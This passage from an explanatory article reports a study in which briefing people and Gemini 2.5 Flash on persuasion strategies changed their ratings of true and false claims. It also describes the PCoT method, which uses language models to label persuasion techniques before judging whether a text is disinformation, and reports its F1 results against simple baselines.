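People can also learn about persuasion before they read anything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* reports an experiment in which 749 American adults rated the believability of true and false claims from 1 to 7. One group first learned about 13 groups of persuasion strategies and read a reminder that the use of persuasion doesn't prove a claim false. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than with no briefing, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. For unfamiliar claims, the gap was 0.42 points wider,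 with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.80. Belief in true claims was practically the same in every group, including one that learned the strategies without the reminder.

The reminder mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models in the same study. When the model was briefed on the strategies without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims didn't fall. With the reminder, it separated true from false claims much better than it did with no briefing. A tool's developers could easily add a similar sentence beside each flag, although there is no direct evidence yet that readers need it.

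### How imperfect labels can help detect disinformation

Technique labels may be more useful as input to another program than as flags for readers. In *PCoT* (Persuasion-Augmented Chain of Thought), a language model first marks each of the six groups of techniques as present or absent in a text and explains each answer. It then receives the text again with this analysis and decides whether the text is disinformation.

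Modzelewski and colleagues tested the method with five models from 2024 on five English datasets. The table shows average F1 for detecting disinformation.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.711 |
| Persuasion analysis and verdict in one step | 0.765 |
| General definition of persuasion, no list of techniques | 0.791 |
| Full method in two steps | 0.815 |

The full method improved on ordinary prompts more for articles, from 0.715 to 0.842, than for social media posts, from 0.700 to 0.758. In the two newest datasets, both of articles, about a third of the texts were disinformation. A rule that labels every text as disinformation would score about 0.5 on those datasets, compared with 0.72 for ordinary prompts and 0.84 for the full method. If half of the posts were disinformation, the same rule would score 0.67 on them, so even the improved 0.758 might not be far above it.

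The labels from the first step were far from perfect, with an average micro-F1 of 0.722 on English news articles that humans had labeled. Answering yes every time would score the same if the average group occurred in 56% of the articles, which is plausible for long texts.

Imperfect labels can still help because they only need to be more common in disinformation than in credible texts. Suppose attacks on reputation occur in 60% of disinformation and 30% of credible texts. A detector with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20% would report them in 44% of disinformation and 32% of credible texts. The difference is smaller but still useful, particularly when a model combines six such signals. In the second step, the model also gets the original text and the explanations, so it can ignore a label that makes no sense. A reader who sees only a coloured sentence can't spot a bad label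 as easily.

The named techniques probably weren't the main reason for the improvement, though, because a general definition of persuasion, without any list, produced about three quarters of the gain. Making the model analyse the text before giving its verdict may matter most. With Llama 3.3 70B, a different method that makes the model check its own answer scored 0.835, almost the same as the 0.843 for *PCoT*, but with Claude 3 Haiku it scored only 0.441, compared with 0.774 for *PCoT*. Newer models already do more reasoning, so they may gain less from the extra step.

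The method works poorly when the first step finds no persuasion. F1 rose only from 0.368 to 0.392 on those texts, but from 0.753 to 0.847 on the others. Part of this gap arises because disinformation is rarer among texts without detected persuasion. If a third of all texts are disinformation, labelling every text as disinformation would give an F1 of about 0.22 on texts without detected persuasion and 0.56 on the rest. But this rarity doesn't fully explain the weak results, since Claude 3 Haiku got worse on texts without detected persuasion, with its F1 falling from 0.295 to 0.177. A false claim in plain language contains no technique to detect, so someone has to check the facts.
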